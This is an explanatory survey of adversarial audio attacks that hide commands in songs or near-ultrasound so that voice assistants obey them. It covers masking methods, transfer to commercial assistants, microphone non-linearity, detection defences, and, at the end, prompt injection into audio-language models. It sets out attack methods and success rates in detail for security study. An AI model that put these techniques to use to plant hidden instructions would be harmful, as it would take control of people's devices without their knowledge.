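In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs because people play songs everywhere, including on YouTube. They attacked a model from Kaldi, the open-source speech recognition toolkit. DeepSpeech outputs letters, whereas this model's neural network assigns each frame of audio a probability for each of several thousand sound units, which are parts of phonemes. A later stage assembles the units into words.

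The method merges the command with the song at the level of these units:

1. A text-to-speech program speaks the command. Kaldi processes the speech, and the attacker notes the likeliest unit in each frame.
2. The attacker shortens the phonemes by removing repeated frames, much as in the 2016 attack on Sphinx, so that the command takes up less of the song.
3. Kaldi processes the song in the same way, which gives the song's own sequence of units.
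4. Gradient descent changes the song until its sequence matches the command's, without moving any sample by more than a fixed amount.

In symbols, the program minimises ‖g(x + δ) − b‖₁ while keeping |δ| ≤ l. Here g(x + δ) is the sequence of most likely units in the altered song, b is the command's sequence and l is the limit on the change to each sample. Taken literally, the formula subtracts the units' identification numbers, but units 5,760 and 5,761 may sound nothing alike, so the program presumably works with the units' probabilities instead. The method does not use the lyrics, and the group avoided songs whose words resembled the command.

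The researchers hid 12 commands, such as "Echo, open the front door", in 26 songs and made more than 200 altered files. When they fed the files directly to Kaldi, it recognised every word of every command. Each file took one to two hours to make, and only four or five seconds of each 20-second clip carried the command. Kaldi was running on a computer, so no phone or smart speaker carried out a command in this test. For playback through the air, the researchers needed far stronger perturbations, nearly as powerful as the song.

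In the files fed in directly, the song was between 14 and 18.6 dB stronger than the perturbation. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a change of less than 4%, too slight to notice. The 4% figure is right for power, since 10^(−14/10) is 0.04, but at 14 dB the perturbation's amplitude is 10^(−14/20), or about a fifth, of the song's.

### Why quiet is not the same as hidden

None of these figures shows whether a person can hear the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's measure compares the perturbation's loudest instant with the recording's, and those may be seconds apart. In a passage of music 20 dB quieter than the loudest chord, a perturbation at −20 dB can be as loud as the music, and during a rest nothing masks it.

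Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, point out that limiting the peak distortion tends to spread a little distortion evenly over the whole recording. Most people in their listening test heard noise in these clips. A signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over a whole clip, has much the same weakness.

Pitch matters as much as timing, because music masks only sounds close in pitch to its own notes. To keep the perturbation inaudible, an attacker needs a loudness limit that varies with frequency and over time.

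### Working out what the music covers

MP3 encoders already calculate such a limit. They make files smaller by discarding detail that people can't hear under the rest of the sound, so they have to estimate where that detail is. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues realised that the same estimate shows an attacker where to add something. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, they compute it roughly as follows:

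1. The program cuts the recording into short frames and finds the spectrum of each. The result is a grid, with time along one side and frequency along the other.
2. It assumes a playback volume. A file doesn't determine how loudly anyone will play it, so the program sets the strongest point in the grid to 95 dB and measures everything else from there.
3. It groups the frequencies into bands on the Bark scale, which divides the range of hearing into about 24 steps. Sounds mask each other mostly within a band and in the bands next to it.
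4. It starts from the threshold of hearing in silence and raises it around each strong component of the music.
5. It stores the result, which is one number for each cell of the grid: the level an added sound must exceed before anyone can hear it.

Qin and colleagues give simple formulas for the fourth step. A masking tone of level L, at position b on the Bark scale, raises the threshold at its own frequency to L − 6.025 − 0.275b. The threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark below the tone's frequency and, if the tone is louder than 40 dB, by 27 − 0.37(L − 40) dB per Bark above it, so louder tones mask more of the higher-pitched sound.

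Suppose the music contains a tone of 1,000 Hz at 60 dB, which lies at 8.5 Bark, and the perturbation contains a tone of 1,100 Hz at 30 dB. The masking threshold at 1,000 Hz is 60 − 8.4 = 51.6 dB. The second tone is 0.62 Bark higher, and the threshold falls by 19.6 dB per Bark, so at 1,100 Hz it is about 12 dB lower, or 39.5 dB. In silence, the threshold at 1,100 Hz would be about 3 dB, and anyone with normal hearing could detect the tone. With the music playing, the tone is about 9 dB below the threshold and can't be heard.

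If the second tone is moved to 2,000 Hz and kept at 30 dB, it is 4.6 Bark away from the music, too far for the music to mask it. The threshold there is the same as in silence, roughly 0 dB, so the tone is plainly audible. In both cases the perturbation is exactly 30 dB quieter than the music.

Masking is also stronger above the music's frequency than below it. The threshold is only 34 dB at 900 Hz, which is about as far below the music as 1,100 Hz is above it. A 36 dB tone would therefore be inaudible at 1,100 Hz but audible at 900 Hz.

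To keep the perturbation under the threshold, Schönherr and colleagues compare two grids at every step of the search:

Φ = H − D

H is the threshold in each cell and D is the level of the changes made so far, so Φ is the room left for further changes. The program blocks changes where there is no room and scales them elsewhere according to the room available, so the perturbation grows mainly where the music is loud enough to cover it. Strict thresholds leave very little room for changes, so the group also added an allowance λ, the number of decibels by which the perturbation may exceed them.

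They also improved the timing of the command. Kaldi recognizes the same words spoken at many speeds, so before the search begins, the program chooses the timing that places the command's sounds where the recording needs the least change.

### What masking cost, and what it achieved

Schönherr and colleagues tested these steps on 70 clips of read speech, using a Kaldi model trained on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They counted how many words of the hidden text the recogniser got wrong and measured how far the perturbation rose above the hearing threshold on average:

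| Version | Wrong words | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 1.4% | 11.6 dB |
| Thresholds with a 20 dB allowance | 64.3% | 7.0 dB |
| The same, with better timing | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |

Hiding the command therefore reduced accuracy, and better timing recovered part of the loss. With no allowance, the error rate for speech went above 100%, which is possible because Kaldi also reported words from the original sentence. Commands were easier to hide in music. At the same settings, the excess was usually about half as large as in speech, so the group recommended music or birdsong over speech.

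An average error rate is a poor measure of how often an attacker gets one perfect clip, so the group also tested 100 random pairs of recordings and hidden texts for each setting. For each pair, the program continued until Kaldi returned the whole text correctly or the search reached a limit. Between 91 and 98 of the 100 pairs succeeded, even with no allowance. In one of the group's examples, Kaldi transcribed a newspaper sentence about a Disney construction project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

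However, errors rose once the hidden command contained more than about four phonemes per second. At that rate, "OK Google, take a picture" would need more than four seconds of soundtrack, compared with about a second as noise in 2016.

The group also compared its clips with those of *CommanderSong*, which used Kaldi too. The group's clips had signal-to-noise ratios of 19.4 dB with no allowance and 21.8 dB with an allowance of 20 dB, against 15.3 dB for *CommanderSong*. The ratio doesn't measure what people hear, so the clips made with no allowance rated as noisier than those made with 20 dB, even though less of their perturbation rose above the threshold.

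Qin and colleagues put the threshold into the loss itself:

ℓ = ℓ_net + α · ℓ_θ

The first term is low when the recogniser returns the target text. The second is the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds the masking threshold, and it is zero if the perturbation stays below the threshold everywhere. The program first finds a small perturbation that works, because reducing a large one to below the threshold proved too hard. It then reduces the audible part, raising α while the recogniser still returns the target and lowering α when it no longer does.

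Researchers attacked Lingvo, a more modern type of speech recogniser in which a single neural network converts the sound spectrum to text. They hid 1,000 sentences, each under a different spoken sentence of about the same length, and Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 hidden sentences without an error. On the clean recordings, it got only 58.6% of the sentences entirely right. Lingvo did better on the hidden sentences because the attack program had tuned each perturbation to Lingvo's parameters.

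Listeners reported noise in these clips hardly more often than in clean ones, so these commands are probably the best hidden in the research covered here. They are also among the most fragile, and their success rate was zero in simulated rooms, where echoes blur the sound. Schönherr and colleagues also fed files straight to the recogniser. When they ran a few through an MP3 encoder, the hidden text came out garbled, as would be expected, because the encoder discards sound in the same places where the attack puts it.

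### Reaching recognisers that nobody outside can inspect

All these attacks needed the recogniser's parameters, which Google, Amazon and Apple keep secret. An attacker without them can make a clip for an open model and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on a model the attacker has never seen.

The first results were mixed. Yuan and colleagues tried the louder songs they had made for playback through the air on two iFLYTEK speech services. "Open the door" and "good night" worked every time, but "airplane mode on" never worked on one of the services. None of the songs worked on DeepSpeech. When the group then ran Carlini and Wagner's method on ten of the songs, it produced versions that both DeepSpeech and Kaldi recognised. This shows that one clip can work on both models if the attacker has the parameters of each.

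Most of the same group went on to attack commercial assistants. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) first crafted commands on Kaldi alone and relied on them to transfer to the target. They had little success, even with a search method meant to produce less specialised perturbations. They then added a second, small model trained to imitate the target. To train it, they had synthetic voices speak ten commands at various speeds and with added noise, sent the clips to the target company's public transcription service, and used the clips that the service understood. This took about 1,500 queries. The small model only had to behave like Google's recogniser on those ten commands, so it didn't matter that it couldn't replace the recogniser in general.

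The search alternates between the two models. Kaldi is well trained on speech in general, and the imitation adjusts for how the particular target processes it. From time to time the program sends a candidate to the real service to check how much of the command it recognizes. For "clear notification", Amazon's service first returned "I don't", then "notification", and finally the whole phrase.

The group played the finished songs to four assistants in October 2019:

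| Assistant | Commands obeyed, transfer alone | Commands obeyed, with the imitation model |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Google Home | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Microsoft Cortana | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Amazon Echo | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The commands included the wake phrase, as in "Okay Google, navigate to my home", so these were complete attacks on real products. But a command counted as a success if the assistant carried it out twice in up to 30 plays. Google Assistant carried out "call 911" and "turn on airplane mode" in 19 of 30 plays each, and "open YouTube" in four. Across all ten commands, it carried out the command in 120 of 300 plays, or 40%.

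Surprisingly, no song made with Kaldi alone controlled an Amazon Echo, even though Schönherr and colleagues had found signs in the Echo's software that it used Kaldi. Two recognisers built with the same toolkit can have quite different parameters, and a perturbation depends on those parameters. It is also surprising that the Echo obeyed all ten commands when Amazon's transcription service recognised only four of them. Chen and colleagues suspect that the Echo accepts doubtful sounds that the service rejects, which fits the compromise that makers of assistants have to make.

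The group tested whether their optimised songs worked better than ordinary speech mixed with music. They used eight commands and played each version ten times from 5 to 15 centimetres away. The optimised songs worked in 46 of the 80 plays. Ordinary synthetic speech, mixed into the same songs at the same signal-to-noise ratio, worked nine times for one command and never for the other seven. The older *CommanderSong* clips never worked. To match the success of the optimised songs, the group usually had to make the ordinary speech much louder, and then people could understand it.

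Both models were needed. Using only a larger imitation model, built from 5,100 queries, got one command out of four through to Google's transcription service. Using two open models and no imitation model also got one in four through.

Unlike Qin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues set no masking threshold for their perturbations and relied on the songs to make the words unintelligible. In the attacks on the four assistants, the songs were on average only 9 to 12 dB stronger than the perturbations, so the perturbations had roughly a quarter to just over a third of the songs' amplitude. Many listeners noticed noise, but hardly anyone made out a command.

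Apple offered no public transcription service to imitate, so the group reused songs made for other companies' assistants, cut off the wake phrase and played them to Siri when it was already listening. Seven commands worked in January 2019, but none worked by July. By then, plain speech mixed with music mostly failed too, so the group guessed that Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech with music behind it.

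### Why hiding and transfer pull against each other

A perturbation can make a recogniser return a command either by containing something like the command's essential sounds, which other recognisers will also pick up, or by exploiting a quirk of one model. Exploiting a quirk takes much less energy, so a search for the quietest perturbation tends to find quirks. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) describes this as overfitting to the model used in the search. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) likewise argues that whether a perturbation transfers to another model may depend more on how robust the added features are than on how similar the two models are.

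Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022) reversed the usual order in *Disappeared Command*. They first made a sound, without music, that many recognisers would accept as the command, then searched for music that would mask it. They did this without querying the services they attacked. The bare sounds succeeded 81.57% of the time on transcription services from iFLYTEK, Tencent and Baidu, and 69.27% with the music added. Adding the music lowered the success rate by about 12 percentage points because sound that hides the command from a person also interferes with the recogniser.

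Other attacks searched for audio that would fool several speech recognisers at once. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) used a varied set of open-source recognisers and sent no queries to its targets. Its clips worked on four online services and 16 open-source recognisers when supplied as audio files. They also worked on two commercial voice-controlled devices when played through the air, though people might still hear the perturbation. *PhantomSound* (2023) did query its targets, about 1,500 times for a chosen command, and worked on five commercial devices.

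### Transfer to the recognisers of 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of transfer mostly test untargeted attacks, which are easier because they succeed if the transcript is wrong in any way. A hidden command must produce particular words in a particular order, so a method that makes a system mistranscribe "turn off the light" may be no use for making it transcribe nonsense as that command.

Even untargeted attacks don't always transfer. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that perturbations transferred readily between recognisers of one family, trained with CTC, but that four attack methods had almost no effect on a small version of OpenAI's Whisper, which has a different design. Whisper normally got about 4% of the words wrong, and the attacks raised that by at most about half a percentage point on average.

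This doesn't make Whisper immune. In an example from *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), the large Whisper model transcribed a sentence about a woman roaming around a park as rambling about the Olympics, followed by the same question three times. The method was not designed for Whisper, and the attacker did not choose those words. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes another attack meant only to produce a wrong transcript. The attacker has no access to the target and works on a public recogniser instead. Older methods add a faint signal to the waveform, whereas this one changes an internal description of the speech and then rebuilds the sound from it.

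Companies often start from a public model and train it further on their own recordings. *TransferBreaker* (2026) found that this gives little protection. Perturbations made on the public model still disrupted the private versions, often almost as well as if the attacker had known their parameters, even after training on up to 1,000 hours of additional data. These attacks were also untargeted, but they suggest that an assistant built on a public recogniser would give an attacker a much better starting point than Chen and colleagues had.

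Current assistants do misrecognise altered sound. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) presents a tool that garbles speech so that recognisers can't transcribe private conversations. Any wrong transcript is a success for the tool's users. Its clips, played from a laptop, defeated Siri on an iPhone 13 Pro in 93% of trials and Google Assistant in 73%.

There is less evidence that attackers can choose the words a recogniser hears. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) reports average transfer rates of 52% to Whisper and 48% to Microsoft's Azure service for clips made on one open recogniser. However, making clips that contain two simultaneous sources of sound is a different task from putting a command into a song, and the paper notes that audio attacks of this kind usually fail to transfer.

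The closest recent work to *CommanderSong* is *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which describes music that makes speech translation models produce a sentence with a meaning the attacker chose. The attack worked about half the time when the music was played through the air. The paper doesn't test phone assistants. Nobody seems to have repeated the *Devil's Whisper* experiment on the Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant of 2026, so the best published success rates for commands hidden in songs are still those from 2019, and the companies have changed their recognisers many times since then.

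## Commands carried above the range of hearing

A command hidden in a song stays hidden only while the music covers it. An attacker could instead move the command to frequencies too high for people to hear. Devices filter out such frequencies, as Vaidya and colleagues expected. But before the filter acts, the microphone creates a copy of the command at ordinary speech frequencies, and that copy passes through.

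### How a microphone makes speech out of ultrasound

In an ideal microphone, the output is proportional to the air pressure, so a 25 kHz tone produces a 25 kHz signal and nothing else. Real microphones and their amplifiers depart from this a little, mostly when the sound is loud. A simple model of this non-linearity adds a squared term:

output = a₁s + a₂s²

Here s is the incoming sound, a₁ is the ordinary amplification and a₂ is a much smaller number that describes the departure from proportionality.

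The attacker plays a high tone, called the carrier, and varies its strength to follow the speech, as an AM radio station does with a radio wave:

s(t) = [1 + m·x(t)] cos(2πf_c t)

The speech waveform is x(t), scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The carrier's frequency is f_c, and m, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the speech varies the carrier. All the frequencies in s lie near f_c, so with a high enough carrier a person hears nothing. Squaring s, and using the identity cos²θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ), gives

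s² = ½[1 + m·x(t)]² + ½[1 + m·x(t)]² cos(4πf_c t)

The second part lies around twice the carrier's frequency, where the filter removes it. The first part expands to

½ + m·x(t) + ½m²·x(t)²

The ½ is a constant voltage, which the microphone's circuit blocks. The middle term is the speech, back at its original frequencies. The last term is distortion. If the speech were a single 400 Hz tone, this term would add an 800 Hz tone with at most a quarter of the 400 Hz tone's amplitude.

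The filter doesn't help because the squaring happens before the signal reaches it. Sound passes through the microphone and amplifier first, then the filter, then the converter that turns the signal into numbers. The filter therefore removes the ultrasound and keeps the speech.

The squared term also explains why these attacks need loud sound at short range. If the ultrasound is 10 dB louder, the recovered speech is 20 dB stronger. In open space, doubling the distance lowers the ultrasound by 6 dB and the recovered speech by 12 dB.

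### DolphinAttack

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang et al., 2017) used this effect to control voice assistants. The Zhejiang University group first tested two bare microphones with a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier. The sound in the air contained only 18, 20 and 22 kHz, but both microphones also produced a signal at 2 kHz.

Speech is harder to recover than a tone because its many frequencies also mix with each other. The group measured how much the MFCCs of a spoken "Hey" were distorted when it was carried on ultrasound. Recognisers can usually handle distortion scores below 8. A recording of ordinary playback scored 3.1, while the ultrasonic version scored 7.6, making it usable but close to the limit.

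For the main tests, the group used a laboratory signal generator and an ultrasonic loudspeaker that produced 125 dB at a distance of 10 cm, about seventy times the sound pressure of the 88 dB commands of 2016. They tried 16 types of device and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa, Cortana and the voice control in an Audi, and succeeded on nearly all of them. They counted a command as successful only if the device recognized every word correctly.

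The range varied from 2 to 175 cm. An iPhone 4s accepted commands from 175 cm and an Amazon Echo from 165 cm, but an iPhone 6s did so only within 4 cm. An iPhone 6 Plus woke up at 2 cm and never accepted a command. Since all these iPhones ran Siri, Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the variation to the microphones and circuits. Background noise also affected the success rate. An Apple Watch accepted "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise.

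Song and Mittal separately demonstrated the same principle in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017). Their commands worked on an Android phone every time from 3 metres and on an Amazon Echo 80% of the time from 2 metres. In *SUAD* (2025), Liu, Zhu and colleagues still treat voice assistants as vulnerable to inaudible commands. They say earlier attacks were limited by distance or needed a clear path to the device, and they send their own signal through solid material instead.

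Zhang and colleagues also suggested that an attacker could put such commands in a YouTube video. They didn't test this, and their measurements give reasons to doubt it would work. Many of the devices responded best to carriers above 24 kHz, which most phones can't play. The group did control an Apple Watch from 2 cm away by playing commands through a phone with an unusually high sampling rate. With lower carriers, some of the sound was audible and resembled crickets.

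### Why a soundtrack has so little room

A digital recording samples the sound pressure at regular intervals and can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate. *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio* (Painter and Spanias, 2000) gives 44.1 and 48 kHz as the usual rates for CDs and digital tape. Ordinary videos use the same rates, so their soundtracks cannot hold frequencies above 22.05 or 24 kHz.

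The limit exists because a wave needs more than two samples per cycle to be distinguishable from a slower one. Sampled at 44.1 kHz, a 25 kHz tone gives the same samples as a 19.1 kHz tone (44.1 − 25 = 19.1). Playing the file therefore produces the 19.1 kHz tone, even through a loudspeaker that can reproduce 25 kHz.

The command also occupies frequencies below the carrier. When speech varies the strength of a carrier at frequency f_c, each speech frequency f appears at both f_c − f and f_c + f, forming two bands called sidebands. Speech with frequencies up to 6 kHz on a 20 kHz carrier would stretch from 14 to 26 kHz. The top of that range doesn't fit in the file, and many people could hear the bottom. To keep the whole signal above 20 kHz, the carrier would have to be above 26 kHz, which no ordinary soundtrack can hold.

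How far down the signal can reach before people hear it depends on the threshold of hearing. Audio engineers commonly approximate the threshold in silence with this formula, which Qin and colleagues also used in their masking attack:

T(f) = 3.64 f^(−0.8) − 6.5 e^(−0.6(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴

Here f is the frequency in kilohertz and T is the faintest audible level in decibels. Beauchamp (2014), in *Terhardt article*, a message to a hearing-research mailing list, cites a textbook that traces it to a 1979 paper by Ernst Terhardt. The first term raises the threshold for low notes. The second lowers it around 3.3 kHz, where hearing is most sensitive. The third is tiny at speech frequencies but grows very quickly above them:

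| Frequency | Threshold of hearing |
|---|---|
| 1 kHz | about 3 dB |
| 16 kHz | about 66 dB |
| 18 kHz | about 105 dB |

A 75 dB tone would be audible at 16 kHz but far below the threshold of hearing at 18 kHz. An attacker would want to use the highest frequency possible, but the file's upper limit is only a few kilohertz higher.

The formula is a rough guide at these frequencies. Painter and Spanias say it represents a young listener with acute hearing, and it applies to single tones in silence. Some measurements suggest that young people hear better than it predicts, so a child may hear a signal that a parent in the same room cannot. In *Effect of age-related extended high frequency hearing loss*, the audiometer's settings imply an average threshold of about 55 dB at 16 kHz for 18-year-olds, 11 dB below the formula's value. In *Audibility threshold for high frequencies in children*, healthy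 children aged 7 to 12 could hear tones up to 18 kHz, with thresholds no more than 25 dB above the audiometer's reference level.

### Fitting a command into near-ultrasound

In 2023, Xia, Chen and Xu showed in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* that a voice command could be carried in near-ultrasound, sound of roughly 16 to 20 kHz, which ordinary loudspeakers can play and most adults hear poorly or not at all. Their signals could extend to 22 kHz, near the highest frequency that audio sampled at 44.1 kHz can hold. The attacker needs no equipment in the room, because the victim's phone, television or computer plays the sound.

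The group first measured which speech frequencies each assistant needed to recognise its wake phrase. Siri needed frequencies up to 6 kHz, while Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana needed only those up to 4 kHz. With two sidebands, a command for Siri would be 12 kHz wide, but the band between 16 and 22 kHz is only 6 kHz wide.

The two sidebands are mirror images and carry the same speech, so NUIT leaves one out. Squaring the signal still recovers the command because it multiplies the carrier by the remaining sideband, which produces tones at the differences between their frequencies. For example, a sideband component 400 Hz away from the carrier produces a 400 Hz tone, which is the original speech frequency.

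Zhang and colleagues had dismissed carriers just below 20 kHz. They reasoned that the microphone's filter would let the carrier through along with the recovered speech and that the mixture would interfere with speech recognition. In the NUIT tests, the carrier did get through, but the assistants ignored it because it was far above the frequencies of speech.

Some people may be able to hear these signals. Many loudspeakers are weaker above 19 kHz, so an attacker has reason to use the lower end of the band, where people hear better. In a test at 18 kHz, the group found that an iPhone X's microphone circuit became noticeably non-linear at about 73 dB. If the circuit behaves similarly at 16 kHz, a sound strong enough to exploit it there would be above the hearing threshold of a young listener with an ear next to the phone. Someone further from the loudspeaker would receive a weaker sound and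 might hear nothing. Xia and colleagues based their claim of inaudibility on the hearing curve and acknowledged that some young people may hear the signals.

### Which devices obeyed

Xia and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on 17 devices. In one, a device plays the sound and its own microphone picks up the command, as when someone watches a video on the phone under attack. In the other, the sound comes from a different device nearby, such as a television. The results by assistant were:

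| Assistant | Devices tested | Obeyed their own loudspeaker | Obeyed another device | Voice check on the wake phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | 7 | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Google Assistant | 8 | 3 | 8 | On phones |
| Alexa | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Cortana | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

More devices responded to commands played through a separate loudspeaker than through their own. The group suggests that some devices' own loudspeakers are weak or too far from the microphone. Only the iPhone 6 Plus resisted both attacks, and it had also resisted DolphinAttack.

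Accounts differ on which assistants require the owner's voice. In *Uncovering the unheard* (2023), a statement from the University of Texas at San Antonio, co-author Guenevere Chen says that only Siri does. According to the paper, Google Assistant on phones does too. The researchers were attacking their own devices, so they could record their own voices. A video made for strangers can't contain every viewer's voice, but a similar voice sometimes works. When Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 other synthetic voices also woke it.

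The group's demonstration page, *What is NUIT?*, lists recordings of attacks played through YouTube, a television, a car's audio system and Zoom calls. In one, an iPhone playing a YouTube video responds to a hidden question about the time. The recordings show that the attack can work through these channels, but not how often it succeeds.

### Short commands and loud speakers

An attack through the device's own loudspeaker has very little time. Once an assistant hears its wake phrase, it mutes the loudspeaker or turns it down so that it can hear the user. In 100 trials with each assistant, this took between 0.77 and 1.53 seconds. A command meant to work on all four assistants therefore has to fit into 0.77 seconds. (The university's statement also gives this as "77 milliseconds", which is a slip.)

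Fast synthetic speech can fit "turn down the volume" or "open the door" into that time. On an iPhone XR, the group could also dial up to five digits in English, nine in Chinese, and three in Spanish or French, which is too few for a typical full phone number. The limit doesn't apply when another device, such as a television, plays the sound, because the assistant can't mute it.

The assistant's spoken reply can also reveal the attack. On iPhones, Siri's voice has a separate volume setting from music and video, so an attacker can silence the reply while the hidden sound keeps playing. On the other devices that obeyed commands from their own loudspeaker, turning down the reply would also have turned down the hidden command. When the sound came from another device, the group could silence the reply on every device that obeyed except a Dell laptop.

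For a device to obey its own loudspeaker, the volume had to be at least 70 to 80% of the maximum, depending on the model. Between devices, the range depended on the loudspeaker and on the assistant. The table gives the greatest distance, in centimetres, at which at least 80% of attempts worked:

| Device playing the sound | iPhone XR | Galaxy S9 | Echo Dot | Google Home 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone XR | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
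| MacBook Pro | 9 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| iMac | 13 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Ford Fusion audio system | 30 | 82 | 210 | 230 |
| Samsung television | 35 | 80 | 350 | 320 |

A television could control a smart speaker across a small room, but an iPhone had to be within 35 cm of the television, closer than a phone on a sofa would be. A video on a MacBook could control an iPhone only if the phone was almost touching the computer. Xia and colleagues attribute the shorter range on phones to the voice check, which rejects wake phrases that are too distorted. An LG phone used as the loudspeaker, whose output was poor above 16 kHz, failed to control any of the 11 devices in this test.

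These distances come from tests in quiet conditions. With an LG phone 25 cm from the loudspeaker, "turn down the volume" worked every time in bedroom-like noise at 30 dB, 90% of the time at 60 dB and 40% at 70 dB. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) sent near-ultrasound to speech-driven language models. Their paper, *Sirens' Whisper*, describes earlier methods, including NUIT, as highly sensitive to the device and its surroundings.

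The video's own soundtrack is another obstacle. When the group mixed the signal with 50 dB of white noise, devices never responded to commands from their own loudspeaker and responded to those from another device only 30% of the time. The researchers think the louder sound made the microphone automatically reduce its sensitivity, which weakened the command. They therefore recommend placing the signal in silent passages, such as the pause after a piece of music, whereas a command hidden under a song needs sound around it. A video with sound throughout would have few suitable places for a near-ultrasound command. Compression can also remove the highest frequencies before the video reaches a viewer.

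### Stopping the command at the microphone

Zhang and colleagues recommended microphones that suppress ultrasound and gave the iPhone 6 Plus as a good example. Xia and colleagues later traced its resistance to its amplifier, which amplified sound less and so stayed linear up to about 115 dB, against 73 dB for the iPhone X. But with a soft voice 30 cm away, the iPhone 6 Plus woke in only 45% of trials and recognised none of the commands, whereas the iPhone X and XR woke and recognised the commands every time at 50 cm.

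Low amplification therefore has a serious drawback as a defence. A microphone that blocked only ultrasound would avoid this drawback but wouldn't stop NUIT, because much of the NUIT signal lies below 20 kHz, in the range that microphones are built to record.

Software could look for traces of the squaring instead. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell recovered commands from ordinary recordings, and it classified all 14 samples correctly in a very small test. NUIT leaves fewer traces. Squaring a signal with both sidebands produces the distortion term x(t)² described above, but NUIT uses only one sideband, so much of that distortion cancels. Xia and colleagues no longer found two of the signs that earlier detectors relied on.

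Their own defence uses the part of the near-ultrasound that survives in the recording. The software separates the recording at 16 kHz, squares the high part and compares the result with the low part:

R = (1/T) ∫ s_low(t) · s_high(t)² dt

The integral covers a slice of length T = 40 milliseconds. Squaring the high part imitates what the microphone did. If the speech in the low part came from near-ultrasound, the low part and the squared high part rise and fall together, and R is large. When a person speaks, the high part contains no copy of the words, so R is small.

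The group tried this on 300 recordings of the wake phrase made with an iPhone XR: 100 of a person speaking, 100 of attacks from the phone's own loudspeaker and 100 of attacks from another phone. The software classified all 300 correctly, but the person spoke from only 5 cm away. The group simulated the check on saved recordings because the assistants' software is closed. They argue that an attacker can't reduce the similarity, but they didn't test any signals designed to evade the check.

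The method needs no new hardware, but a device would have to run the check before discarding the frequencies above speech. The check would probably miss DolphinAttack, because a microphone's filter removes most sound above 20 kHz before the recording reaches the software, which leaves little to compare.

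## Commands aimed at models that take sound in directly

The attacks on phones and smart speakers in 2016 and the years after had to make a speech recogniser transcribe the attacker's words. An audio-language model processes sound without first transcribing it, so a hidden sound can change what an assistant does without resembling any words.

### How sound reaches the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. It predicts the next token of its reply from all the vectors so far, adds that token to the sequence and repeats.

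In an audio-language model, the sequence also contains sound. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 such models in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. Nine compute vectors for the sound and convert them into the kind the model uses for text. Three replace each slice of sound with the nearest entry in a fixed list of patterns, so the sound becomes tokens too. One combines both methods.

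A model that takes sound in directly receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the sound as one sequence, and nothing in it reliably separates instructions from material to analyse. An attacker can exploit this by planting an instruction in the material, which is known as prompt injection. Text-only models have the same weakness, and a transcript containing "delete all emails" could mislead one, but a filter or a person could at least find those words in the transcript.

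### Which assistants work this way in late 2026

In June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that can act across apps, for example by drafting an email or by editing and sharing photos. Apple released the software on schedule in September. The iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and some iPads and Macs run a model that Apple calls "natively multimodal" and uses for dictation and for Siri's voice. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists speech among the model's inputs, so these devices contain a model that takes sound in directly. However, Apple's two descriptions don't specify whether a spoken request to Siri reaches a model as sound or as dictated text.

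Google's and OpenAI's models can also work without a transcript. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, gave recordings to several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, and to OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio. Google's assistant on a phone or smart speaker may still use a transcript, because a company can put a separate speech recogniser in front of the same model. Chen and colleagues count the voice modes of Gemini and ChatGPT among the products built on audio-language models, but they didn't test either one.

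### A video overheard and a video handed over

Futurism introduced Chen's research with the example of a YouTube video that plays in the background and hijacks a smart speaker or a phone's assistant. The experiments instead covered cases where a user asks a model about a recording.

When a phone overhears a video, nobody has activated its voice assistant, so the soundtrack has to supply the wake phrase, pass any voice check and deliver the command, using sound that travels from a loudspeaker across a room to the phone's microphone.

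When a user asks a model about a video, the model is already processing the soundtrack, so the attacker needs no wake phrase. Checking the user's voice doesn't help, because the request really does come from the user. If the user uploads the file, the sound never travels through the air. However, someone must ask a vulnerable model about that particular video. A million views might produce only a few such requests, and the attacker can't know whether the user will ask for a transcript, a summary or the name of a song.

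The user may also play the video, so the attacker has reason to make the change to the soundtrack hard to notice. But Chen and colleagues point out that some software agents fetch audio from web pages and messages by themselves. If nobody plays the file, the attacker doesn't need to hide the command.

In an intermediate case, the owner is talking to an assistant while a video plays nearby. The owner has already woken the assistant, but the attacker's sound still has to cross the room and compete with the owner's voice.

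### How AudioHijack works

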